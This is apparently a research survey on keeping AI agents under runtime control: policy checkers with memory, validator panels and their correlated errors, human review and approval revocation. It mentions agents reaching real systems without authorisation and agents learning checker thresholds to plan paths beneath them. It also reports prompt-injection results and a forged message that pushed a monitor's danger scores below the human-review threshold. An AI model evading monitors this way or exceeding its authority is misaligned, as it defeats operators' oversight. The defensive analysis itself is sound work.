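To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93.2–95.2% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a simple list of permitted tools for each task blocked 82.7–86.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that can take dozens of steps, Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks and the tool list blocked 32.4%.

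Some of this advantage may not come from memory, because Sapien also restricts the values in each call, such as the recipient of a payment, whereas the tool list permits any values. A fairer test of memory would compare Sapien with a policy that restricts values but ignores history. On each benchmark, over 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning, usually in text that the agent wrote, and fixed code can't evaluate meaning.

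Sapien would be harder to use for infrastructure repairs. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, and a repair request like "restore the service and find the cause" is vague. Many infrastructure agents also start from an alert instead of a user's request, and an attacker may have written part of the alert. An operator would need a trusted description of each kind of incident to generate the policy from.

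### One history for several agents

In the examples so far, one agent performs every step. Chen and colleagues describe a leak spread across three agents. An accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the result into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its normal job, and no single agent's history contains the whole leak. The shared memory in Chen and colleagues' checkpoint can link the three steps, but only if the data passes through tools that report to the checkpoint. If the finance agent gets the payroll data through a script that is not connected to the checkpoint, the link is missing.

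A shared memory must also be up to date. Suppose a database has two restorable copies, and one must always remain. Two agents clearing disk space each propose to delete a different copy. If the checker judges both requests before either deletion runs, it approves both, because each appears to leave one copy. Muruaga's condition that the checker handle one action at a time prevents this, provided the checker also counts approved deletions that have not yet run. Kyvvu's shared record can lag when many agents act at once, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss violations.

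Delegation is easier to control because authority passes down a chain. In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its role and the agent above it have. It inherits every forbidden combination and the impact budget already used. If the limit on total impact is 0.5 and the agents above have used 0.3, the sub-agent can act only on resources with an impact of 0.2 or less. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows at any step down the chain. Kaptein and colleagues consider what happens in the other direction, when a sub-agent returns a result that may contain sensitive information. They say the result should carry at least the highest sensitivity the sub-agent touched, but they leave open what else should return with it.

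None of this links the actions of agents that start from separate tasks. Muruaga's software keeps its memory only until the session ends, and it allowed a test attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next. The agent that maintains Elasticsearch begins a new investigation every five minutes. If each one counted as a session, the checker would lose its record of earlier actions each time. A memory that never expired would be no better, because after a few weeks the agent would have performed one action from nearly every forbidden pair, and the checker would refuse the other from then on.

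### Harms that the record does not contain

Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that operators need "trajectory assurance", meaning assurance that an agent's behaviour as a whole stays within the limits set by the standards that govern the system. Neither of their two examples involves an attacker. In one, an agent manages a 5G network that reserves some capacity for the emergency services. The agent moves capacity away from them in small steps, each of which passes a local check, until the network can no longer recover within the time the rules require. In the other, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each is justified, but together they break a rule on how long patients must stay under observation.

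Giving the checker a memory would help with both. Suppose the 5G agent may take at most 5% of the remaining reserve at a time. After ten steps at that limit, the emergency services have 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of their original capacity, and a checker that remembers the starting level can refuse the next step. But someone must decide how low the reserve may go. That depends on how much traffic an emergency would bring and how fast the agent could return the capacity, and a record of the agent's past actions doesn't show either.

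Lotfi and colleagues say that current tools leave two gaps. The tools enforce rules that don't come from the governing standards, so a forbidden sequence of actions can pass if nobody wrote a rule for it, and they enforce those rules only on single agents. The claim about single agents is too sweeping, since Chen and colleagues and Kaptein and colleagues both describe checks across several agents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the problem exists, but they propose no method and report no measurements, so their paper doesn't show how often it occurs.

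At the water tank, a record of valve settings can't show that the town is drawing less water than usual, but a level sensor will detect the rising water. On the cloud platform, suppose nobody knew about the flaw in the older release until a researcher published it the day after the repair. Every approval was right when the checker gave it, and the agent had no more actions to propose by the time the flaw was published. Protecting the servers therefore requires something that keeps examining them, such as a regular scan for known flaws.

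An agent could also learn where the thresholds are and plan a path that stays below them. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't do this, but call the assumption fragile. It is harder to rely on after the cases in 2026 in which developers' own agents reached real systems without authorisation.

### The cost of refusing harmless sequences

A checker with a longer memory has more reasons to refuse actions, and some of its refusals will be wrong. With all of Muruaga's protections active, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. These figures cover six kinds of check, so they don't isolate the effect of forbidding combinations of actions. Tiffany and colleagues report a smaller loss of one to five tasks out of 97, depending on the model. Some tasks failed for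 trivial reasons, for example because a policy required "London Luxury Hotel" and the database contained "London Luxury". The agent found a permitted alternative after only 17 of the 54 refusals on AgentDojo.

Small error rates add up over a long repair. If Chen and colleagues' 1.96% rate of wrong interference applied independently to each of the roughly 30 tool calls in one of the Elasticsearch agent's investigations, the chance of at least one wrong interference would be 1 − 0.9804³⁰, or about 45%. Kaptein and colleagues recommend starting a new policy in observation mode.

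In infrastructure, stopping a sequence halfway can also do damage. A rule on sequences usually takes effect at the last step, when the earlier ones have already happened. If the checker refuses the rollback at step 4, it prevents the break-in, but the servers still have an open port and the faulty release. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, blocking an action ends the task, which would leave the servers in that state. A safe refusal would also require closing the port and calling an engineer. That requires a plan for undoing the sequence as a whole as well as each step, because undoing step 3 by restoring the old password, for instance, would lock the service out of its database again.

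### Whether a checker with memory is still action certification

A checker with a shared memory still approves or rejects one action at a time, so defenders of action certification can accept it without abandoning their position. They are also right that checking single actions can prevent harm from a sequence. If somebody has described the dangerous sequence and the checker has a record of the earlier steps, it can block the step that would complete the sequence.

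But the reason to trust the approval is now different. To rely on the refusal of a log export, an operator needs to know that the list of forbidden combinations is complete, that every agent's actions reach the memory, that the memory is up to date, and that it lasts long enough. These are claims about the whole installation, and examining the export, however carefully, cannot establish them. Muruaga's theorem makes this dependence explicit, since an operator must establish its conditions before the checker considers any action.

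A checker with shared memory and shared policy therefore certifies individual actions, but relies on system assurance to justify its decisions. If an operator connected only half of its agents to such a checker, the approvals would look the same and the signatures would be valid, but each action would be checked against an incomplete history.

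## How far an approver can be trusted

A checker with a complete history can still misjudge the action it is reviewing. Supporters of action certification think a good checker can keep such mistakes rare. Those who favour system assurance doubt that anyone can show how rare they are, so they want a system that stays safe when the checker is wrong.

### Small error rates and many proposals

In the experiment by He and Yu, a panel of validators wrongly approved 0.3% of unsafe changes. If p is the share of unsafe proposals that a checker approves, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of at least one wrong approval in n unsafe proposals is

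1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.003, that chance is about 26% for 100 unsafe proposals and 95% for 1,000. Suppose a company's agents propose 200 changes a day, of which 1% are unsafe. They will make 100 unsafe proposals in 50 days and 1,000 in about 16 months. If the company can accept one wrong approval every ten years on average, its checker must approve no more than 1 in 7,300 unsafe proposals, a rate about 22 times lower than 0.3%.

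The company could also make unsafe proposals rarer by using a better agent or fixed rules that block the obvious ones. Halving the number of unsafe proposals would halve the expected number of wrong approvals if the checker's error rate stayed the same. But that rate might rise, because the remaining unsafe proposals would probably be harder to judge.

The formula treats every proposal as new, but an agent can resubmit a refused one, and the panel may answer differently. If a panel would approve a particular unsafe change one time in five, an agent that submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting it approved. An operator therefore needs to apply a refusal to later versions of the same request.

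Attackers can also look for a checker's mistakes. He and Yu acknowledge that someone could plant instructions for the validators in a contract or its evidence, since the validators have to read both. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a language model scored each tool call for danger, and a person had to decide on every call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When the developers attacked their own system with a forged user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so no person would have seen the call. An error rate measured on ordinary mistakes doesn't predict how a checker will perform against attacks like this.

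### What a clean test can show

He and Yu's figure comes from 600 trials, made up of 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each. The repeats measure how much the validators' answers vary but add no evidence about hazards outside the 120. The scenarios also resemble one another, because He and Yu generated them from 12 families of templates, such as pruning backups and editing permissions.

Their 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 0.8%, accounts for the repeated runs because they calculated it by resampling whole scenarios. But resampling can only reuse the scenarios they wrote. If the panel had made no mistakes, the same method would have given an interval from 0 to 0, even though the panel might still make mistakes on other scenarios.

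A simple formula gives a better limit when a test finds no failures. If a checker makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A checker with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of making no mistakes in n such trials, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. It also warns that the result can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since 3/n is an upper limit and not an estimate.

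| Claim about the unsafe approval rate | Independent unsafe trials needed, all refused |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | 120 |
| Below 0.5% | 600 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 7,300 | 21,900 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even a perfect score on He and Yu's scenarios would therefore have supported a limit of only 2.5%, counting each scenario once. Treating all 600 trials as independent, the most generous reading, would lower the limit to 0.5%. A single mistake by the checker during the test raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 47,000.

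Running 30,000 trials would cost about $2,400, at the roughly $0.08 per decision of He and Yu's largest panels. Writing 30,000 different unsafe changes and establishing that each one is unsafe would be harder. If two engineers each spent ten minutes on every change, they would need 5,000 hours apiece. The company in the example would have to wait 41 years for live operations to supply the cases, and it would still have to find out which approvals had been wrong.

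A language model could write and label the cases much faster, but it might miss the same hazards as the validators. Zabolotnii ran one test with labels from two separate sessions of the same model. The sessions agreed on all 72 decisions, but Zabolotnii acknowledges that sessions of the same model can make the same errors. The results also go out of date whenever a provider changes the model behind a validator.

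### The same limit for whole systems

System assurance also has this problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which means about 10¹⁰ hours between failures on average. Observing one failure would take an average of over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies side by side.

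Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach the same limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking how reliable an observer should believe a system is after it has run for some time without failing. If the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who started with no opinion should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

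A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose first eight agents were all safe could therefore be only 90% confident that the ninth will be. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the projects are alike.

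Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. In tests of a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also add a new fault, so earlier evidence doesn't fully apply to the repaired program.

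Butler and Finelli describe one exception relevant to approvers. A system needs much less testing time if it receives few inputs in use and engineers can test it quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that handles one input a day would need 1.3 years. A panel that judges 200 changes a day in a few seconds each is closer to the second program. But Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, and for an approver, this takes the most effort.

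The safety case for the water tank has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its shut-off function may fail no more than once in 200 uses. By the rule of three, showing this takes 600 tests without a failure, or 50 years of monthly tests. The water company can shorten this by combining its records with those of other sites that have the same valve and similar conditions. A hundred such valves would supply 600 tests in six months. Combining records is reasonable for valves because their design stays the same for years. It is harder to justify for agents, because two operators may use different models, prompts and tools, and any of these can change within a week.

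A second layer of protection also reduces the testing needed. Suppose the approver lets through 1 in 100 unsafe valve settings and the shut-off fails 1 time in 200. If the failures are independent, only 1 in 20,000 unsafe settings leads to an overflow. About 900 tests without a failure would support the two separate figures, whereas testing the combined figure directly would take about 60,000. This is a strong argument for system assurance, but it doesn't apply to the log export, which has no second layer, so the approver's error rate is the error rate of the whole arrangement. At the tank, the argument holds only if the approver and the shut-off fail independently, which they might not if both relied on one faulty level sensor.

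### Shared blind spots

A panel of validators also gets much of its strength from multiplying small failure probabilities, which is valid only if the validators fail independently. Butler and Finelli illustrate this with three versions of a program that vote on every output, each of which fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the chance that two versions fail on the same input within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without the assumption of independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

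Testing can disprove that versions of a program fail independently, but it can't establish independence at the level that critical systems need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about 1,000 times as frequent as independence implies. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could still test the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

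People who work separately can still make the same mistakes because some problems are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version of a program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose 90% of unsafe proposals are easy to judge, and each validator wrongly approves 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each validator approves half of those. Each validator then wrongly approves 5.9% of unsafe proposals overall. If their errors were independent, three validators would all approve the same unsafe proposal in 0.02% of cases. In this example, the rate is 1.25%, about 60 times higher, even though no validator influences another.

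He and Yu tested the effect of shared errors by simulation, resampling the validators' recorded results so that mistakes coincided more or less often. A correlation of 0 means that mistakes coincide only by chance, and a correlation of 1 means that they always coincide.

| Correlation between errors | Unsafe changes approved by the mixed panel | Unsafe changes approved by a panel from one model family |
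|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

Full correlation raised the mixed panel's unsafe approvals from 0.1% to 8.4%, but raised its refusals of safe changes only from 3.0% to 4.1%. An operator who watched for false alarms would barely notice the change.

More worryingly, the panel from one family approved 21.0% of the unsafe changes in the main experiment, exactly the rate simulated for fully correlated errors. With independent errors it would have approved 4.9%. The extra copies of the model therefore seem to have added almost nothing. He and Yu advise operators to assume a high correlation, up to 1, between validators from one family unless they have good evidence that it is lower.

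Good evidence would need a much larger test. He and Yu estimated the correlations from 100 scenarios, only 30 of them unsafe. A validator that approves one unsafe change in ten would make about three such mistakes in 30 unsafe scenarios, too few to show whether another validator tends to make the same mistakes. He and Yu also measured validators in pairs, and they say this method can miss cases where three or more fail together.

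Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they allow for it when they design physical protection. Suppose a tank has two float switches, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If the failures were independent, both switches would fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if 5% of each switch's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as ice or a technician who makes the same wiring mistake on each, they fail together about once in 1,700 uses. The second switch still helps, but much less than it would if the failures were independent.

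Engineers can remove many shared causes of failure in hardware. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults when components have separate housings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. In He and Yu's system, each validator runs in a separate sandbox, which stops one from interfering with another. But a sandbox can't remove a misconception that two models acquired from the same training data, or correct a false record that both read.

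Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes a system more reliable, but they say it is very difficult to show by how much. Diversity therefore improves safety more than confidence in safety. An operator has good reason to use a mixed panel, but this doesn't justify multiplying its members' error rates and presenting the result as evidence.

### When no check detects the fault

Even independent checks miss a fault that none of them looks for. Zabolotnii's study of the Runtime Assurance Contract (September 2026, corrected in October) separates how well the detectors work from how a system combines their results. Using files that AI coding agents proposed to write, Zabolotnii compared the contract's rule, that an action must pass every mandatory check, with a weighted score.

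Three detectors checked for writes outside the permitted folders, for embedded passwords or keys, and for tampering with tests. Each alarm added its weight to a total, and the scoring system refused the write if the total reached a threshold. Zabolotnii took the weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and the threshold (0.6) from an example in a company's documentation. With these values, no single alarm can block a write, because the largest weight is only 0.45. The scoring system let through 56 of the 63 faulty writes that it should have blocked, and the other seven set off two alarms.

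The mandatory checks blocked all 63. So did the score rule after Zabolotnii tuned it in hindsight, and it then matched the mandatory checks on every case. Zabolotnii proves that when alarms are either on or off, the two rules agree exactly when the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one alarm is enough for a refusal. A weighted score is therefore as strict as mandatory checks only when the weights no longer affect the decision.

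Zabolotnii wrote the cases behind these results. The mandatory checks initially let through seven of another 24 cases, which needed human review, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors until they caught those too. The cases that another company's model wrote blind were a fairer test. The tuned score and the mandatory checks let through the same 35 of the 79 faults in these cases, and the score with the documentation's weights let through 78.

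Zabolotnii examined all 35. Two were errors in the test set-up, 11 were dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six were outside what the detectors were supposed to cover. The remaining 16 were real misses, which is 26% of the 62 faults (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). They included passwords split across several lines and settings that silently stop tests from running.

Zabolotnii's result fell from a perfect score to one miss in four when someone else wrote the test cases. He and Yu's 0.3% may also depend on who wrote the cases, because they wrote their own, and the scenarios they held back came from the same templates as the rest. Zabolotnii's percentage doesn't carry over to infrastructure, because the cases involve code and are not a sample of real faults.

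Voting, weights, thresholds and vetoes only combine what the detectors report, so no decision rule can make up for a missing detector. If none of the validators has a list of known software flaws, all of them may approve a rollback to a vulnerable release, and a stricter voting threshold would not prevent this. Identifying that the list is missing is a task for hazard analysis.

### Adding up risks or taking the worst

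The same issue arises when a system scores how much harm a change could do. He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance uses the largest of several risk factors, but their later design, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, uses a weighted sum. The invented scores below show how the largest factor can differ from an equally weighted average.

| Change | Irreversibility | Reach and privilege | Data sensitivity | Average | Maximum |
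|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only backup | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Adjust a shared setting | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Move a customer database | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Averaging the risk factors gives deleting the only backup a lower score than adjusting a setting. An operator could lower the threshold for strict review to 0.37 to catch the deletion, but then the adjustment would need strict review too. Taking the highest factor as the score avoids this, because the score passes the threshold whenever any one factor does. Mandatory checks work in much the same way, but this method also handles risks that vary in degree.

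Scoring an action by its highest risk factor has its own weakness, which is that the other factors don't affect the score. Moving the database scores 0.6 because each factor is 0.6, but it would score the same if two of them were zero. An operator who thinks several moderate risks add up to a serious one needs a separate rule for that.

The maximum is the safer default for choosing how strictly to review a change, because it typically errs by giving too little weight to a combination, while a sum can hide a disaster. Written rules that set a minimum level of review for certain changes, as in He and Yu's later design, make a sum less risky. Neither method helps if someone wrongly scores the irreversibility of the deletion at 0.1.

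### Human reviewers

High-risk changes often need a person's signature as well, and people's mistakes are hard to measure too. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Psychologists have found it in experiments with pilots and doctors, but the main experiments on approving agents' actions did not measure it. He and Yu did not test their warning about careless approval. In Muruaga's tests a simulated person gave the approvals, and Zabolotnii's reviewers followed a script. None of these experiments shows how often a tired engineer would sign an unsafe firewall change, or whether a panel would do better.

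A reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading when unsafe requests are rare. If one request in 500 is unsafe, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.8% of the time. An operator therefore needs to know what share of the unsafe requests a reviewer catches.

If a panel screens requests first, the reviewer sees even fewer unsafe ones. Suppose agents propose 10,000 changes, 100 of them unsafe, and the panel performs as well as it did in He and Yu's experiment. It would approve about 9,600 changes, and on average fewer than one of those would be unsafe. A person who had to sign off on them all would almost never find anything wrong, and would have little reason to keep looking.

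The panel also refuses about 307 safe changes and nearly all of the 100 unsafe ones. If engineers are allowed to overturn refusals, they will find that three in four were mistaken, and they may come to expect any refusal to be a mistake. If they wrongly overturn 5% of the correct refusals, about five unsafe changes will run, compared with an average of 0.3 from the panel's own mistakes. An operator who measures the panel's error rate but not the engineers' may therefore miss most of the risk.

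A signature adds the most protection when the person's mistakes differ from the panel's. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of unsafe changes. If those misses are independent of the panel's, the combined miss rate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, but it stays at 0.3% if the reviewer simply follows the panel. Automation bias is thus another form of common-cause failure. In He and Yu's later design, reviewers see the validators' votes along with the evidence, which could encourage them to follow those votes. An operator could hide the votes until the reviewer has recorded a decision, though nobody has tested this in their design.

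Reducing the number of requests gives reviewers more time for each. The combined design by He and Yu would have left about 159 of 500 test contracts for people to sign. In an eight-hour day, one person could spend three minutes on each of those, but less than one minute on each if all 500 needed signing. Three minutes may be enough for a simple firewall rule, but probably not for a log export whose contents someone has to inspect.

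Zabolotnii's contract deals with overload more directly. A required review counts as available only if a qualified person has time to complete it before the deadline. If nobody does, the system postpones the action or stops, and never approves it automatically. This prevents reviewers from rushing approvals when the queue is long. This rule suits a firewall change better than a command to close the tank's valve, which can't wait.

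Operators also need to be careful about what they infer from a reviewer's record. Microsoft recommends watching its Azure agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the patterns that the user always approves. A pattern that comes up twice a day for four weeks would have 56 approvals and no refusals. By the rule of three, as many as 5% of such proposals could still deserve a refusal. Even that figure assumes that the reviewer read all 56 carefully, and a careless reviewer would also approve them all.

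A better way to measure reviewers is to plant unsafe requests among the real ones and count how many they approve. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 1%, an operator would need about 300 planted requests, all refused. At one per reviewer each working day, this would take well over a year. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would cut the time to about six weeks, but the average could hide one careless person. Planted requests also make unsafe requests less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. The software that carries out changes must refuse every planted request, even a signed one, because otherwise a request that a reviewer wrongly approved could cause real harm.

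## Whether an approval still holds when the action takes effect

A correctly approved change can still do harm if something else in the system changes first. Suppose a panel approves a firewall rule for a group of servers that all host public web pages. Two minutes later, an engineer adds a database to the group. The rule exposes the database when the agent applies it, even though the signatures on the approval are valid.

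An approval can be out of date by the time the action takes effect, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Stricter review makes the problem worse because it takes longer. In their work on Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu assumed that half of all human reviews take over 12 minutes, one in 20 over 45 minutes, and one in 100 over two hours. Because the most dangerous changes need a person's approval, they tend to be made on the oldest evidence.

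Defenders of action certification can answer that the system should check each action again just before it takes effect. Supporters of system assurance doubt that this is enough, because a second check helps only if it covers the fact that changed.

### Expiry, comparison and counters

The simplest remedy is to let approvals expire. In the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, a certificate lapses when its validity period ends or its evidence gets too old. A short period leaves less time for things to change, but the engineer could still add the database in the first ten seconds. Short time limits also conflict with slow reviews. If evidence may be at most ten minutes old, at least half of human reviews would finish too late under He and Yu's assumption. Collecting new evidence wouldn't help, because reviewers sign a digest of the evidence they saw, so new evidence would need new signatures.

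The broker therefore also compares the live state with the original evidence just before it makes the change. It refuses if the two differ by more than a margin, which He and Yu leave to the operator's policy. The margin has to be fairly wide for readings such as latency, which vary from second to second, while most settings should match exactly. In the firewall example, the comparison reveals the problem only if the evidence included a list of the servers in the group. If it included only the group's existing rules, which haven't changed, the broker goes ahead. The comparison is therefore reliable only if somebody has worked out beforehand which facts the approval depends on.

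Even this comparison leaves a small gap. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that a check just before a call to an outside system narrows the gap but can't close it, because the state may change while the call is on its way. Closing the gap requires the system that holds the state to compare versions and make the change in one indivisible step. Kubernetes can do this for a single object. An update can carry the version number of the object it started from, and Kubernetes rejects the update if that number has since changed. This check doesn't detect relevant changes in other objects.

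The epoch counter in Semantic Quorum Assurance is a broader remedy, because any committed change makes earlier approvals out of date. If the engineer's change raised the counter, the gate would refuse the firewall rule even if nobody had listed the relevant facts.

The drawback is that unrelated changes cancel approvals too. Suppose agents and engineers commit one change every four seconds on average, at random times. The panel's median time for a high-risk change is 4.12 seconds, and the chance that nobody commits anything else in that time is

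e^(−4.12/4) ≈ 36%

Nearly two-thirds of these approvals would be out of date as soon as the panel gave them, and an approval that waited 12 minutes for a signature would almost never still hold.

He and Yu therefore keep separate counters for separate parts of the infrastructure, such as a Kubernetes namespace, a cloud account or a database cluster, so a change in one part leaves approvals in the others valid. This allows parallel work but gives up some protection. In the earlier example of the order service, the agent opened a port and later rolled the servers back to a release with an old flaw. With a single counter, opening the port would have cancelled any approval of the rollback given before then, and the panel would have had to look again. With separate counters for the firewall and the release, that approval would still stand. Separate counters are safe only for parts that don't affect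 one another, and an operator has to establish that for the infrastructure as a whole.

### Withdrawing authority

The Sovereign Assurance Boundary has a second kind of counter, the revocation epoch. It rises when the operator's software or staff withdraw authority, not with every change to the infrastructure. The broker then refuses any certificate with an older number.

A revocation controller watches for reasons to do this. He and Yu list validators that become less accurate, evidence that goes stale or missing, a new or restored policy version, an intrusion or severe outage, a suspected key leak, and an operator who calls a halt or reverses a change by hand. The controller's response depends on how far the problem extends.

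| What the controller withdraws | Possible reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates not yet used | A new policy version | The broker refuses them |
| Permission for a class of actions, a service or a region | An intrusion | The airlock admits no new proposals there |
| A validator | A drop in its accuracy | It can't vote |
| An execution identity | A leaked credential | Certificates tied to the old credential stop working |
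| Part of the agent's autonomy | Unreliable validators | More actions need a person's approval |
| All automatic approval | An operator's emergency hold | Every action needs a person's approval |

The airlock checks for a suspension before it chooses a review path, so a suspended action can't get through by a different path.

Revoking a certificate can stop only an action that hasn't happened yet. Once the firewall rule is in place, revoking its certificate doesn't close the port. He and Yu's ledger marks the certificate for follow-up, and someone has to compensate for the change, here by deleting the rule. To find other changes that need attention, the operator can check recent certificates against the updated policy and see which would now fail.

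Expiry has the same limit. A certificate may last five minutes, but the rule it authorised stays until somebody removes it, even if the outage that justified the rule ended the same night. An operator could avoid this by giving the rule itself an end date.

In He and Yu's prototype, 95% of revocations reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. A real network would be slower than their single workstation, but the larger delay would usually come before the revocation, because a stolen key may go unnoticed for weeks. Brokers may also keep a local copy of the revocation state. If that copy can be a minute old, a withdrawn certificate can work for another minute. He and Yu require operators to limit the copy's age. If a broker can't get fresh revocation state, it refuses every action at levels L3 and L4, which include adding machines and changing firewalls.

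Two situations need more care than He and Yu give them. One is a severe outage, which can itself cause the controller to suspend the affected part. Suspension stops an agent from making things worse, but it also removes the agent when operators most want a quick repair. In He and Yu's example, the agent changes the firewall to end an outage. Operators would have to exempt the kinds of outage they expect the agent to repair.

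Revocation can also interrupt a repair and cause an outage. This happens if the controller cancels the agent's certificates after the agent has rotated the database credentials but before it has passed on the new ones.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

Shajari's approach, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, ties an agent's authority to the evidence that justifies it. That evidence must be valid and applicable. A test report is valid if it is authentic and hasn't expired, and it is applicable if today's conditions match those of the test. Tests of a trading agent in a calm market remain valid during a crash, but they are a poor guide to how the agent will behave then.

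In symbols, the evidence that counts at time t is

E*(t) = {e : e is valid at t, and e applies to the state X(t)}

Software works out which claims this evidence supports, such as "the agent trades safely without supervision". It then applies the operator's policy to those claims and the current state to decide what the agent may do. The agent's authority can never exceed a limit set by the person or organisation it works for. Authority shrinks when evidence stops applying and can recover when it applies again. A counter called the authority epoch increases whenever the agent's authority shrinks or grows.

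Shajari illustrates this with an order that an agent has permission to place under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The software that protects the final step refuses the order, which now needs a completely new authorisation. The policy already linked the limit to the evidence, so the limit changed without anyone editing a rule. A system that cancelled approvals only when somebody edited a policy or a permission would have let the order through.

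The water tank example shows how this could help in a plant. When the contractor fits the larger pump, the agent's test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the agent would lose control of the valve until somebody repeated the tests. The same could happen when a developer replaces the model.

All this depends on someone or something reporting the change to the pump. Shajari acknowledges that an unobserved change leaves the old authority in force, because the epoch doesn't advance. An agent might also behave better in tests than in operation. Valid and applicable evidence would then still justify too much authority, and Shajari's model doesn't yet deal with this.

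Shajari tested the approach in one simulated domain, a trading program with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and in normal conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered conditions that the evidence did not cover, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. Its authority recovered when the market returned to normal. Under a more tolerant policy, the same change in the market lowered the limit to $5,000 and the agent could still trade live, so an agent's authority depends on the policy as well as the evidence.

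In another test, the agent had an order authorised under epoch 1, the epoch then rose to 2, and the gateway rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker. A change to the dashboard's colour theme, which was unrelated to the evidence, didn't change the epoch or cancel anything. These tests show that the mechanism responds correctly when a change is reported to it, but not that it would detect a crash by itself or that a real broker's systems would reject an outdated order already on its way.

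An authority epoch also can't replace approval of the particular action. Shajari describes an agent that may place orders of up to $10,000 and has an $8,000 order waiting that the compliance department has cleared. If the department withdraws its clearance, the order should no longer go ahead, but the epoch doesn't change because the agent's general authority is the same as before. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases but has not built it.

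The single epoch can also cancel too many approvals, because it covers everything the agent may do. If new evidence reduces an infrastructure agent's authority over databases, its pending approvals for network changes lapse as well. An agent close to a threshold could keep losing and regaining authority. Shajari suggests a waiting period before an agent regains authority, much as ASTM tells aircraft designers to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

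### What a refusal costs

Expired certificates, changed settings and old epochs all lead to a refusal. Failing closed is the right response for most configuration changes. The main drawback is delay, which can still be considerable because an outage may last longer while the agent seeks a new approval.

In a plant, the process continues during the delay. Suppose the tank is filling, the agent orders the valve to close, and the epoch has just risen because the water company withdrew an unreliable validator. The broker refuses the order even though it is correct. If a person takes 12 minutes to approve it again, the water can rise another 6 m. In 45 minutes it could rise 22.5 m, more than twice the height at which the tank overflows, so the refusal would cause the accident that the checks were meant to prevent.

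Power grids have the same problem when generation suddenly falls short and operators may have to disconnect some customers to keep the frequency from collapsing. Refusing the command to disconnect them because its approval expired 30 seconds earlier could turn a local power cut into a much larger one.

A plant therefore needs a safe fallback for when an agent's action is refused or its authority is revoked, such as the simple controller that takes over in a Simplex design. When the operator withdraws the agent's authority over the valve, something else must take control of it at the same moment. The fallback in He and Yu is human approval, and Shajari's agent keeps a narrower set of permissions, but neither response itself closes the valve.

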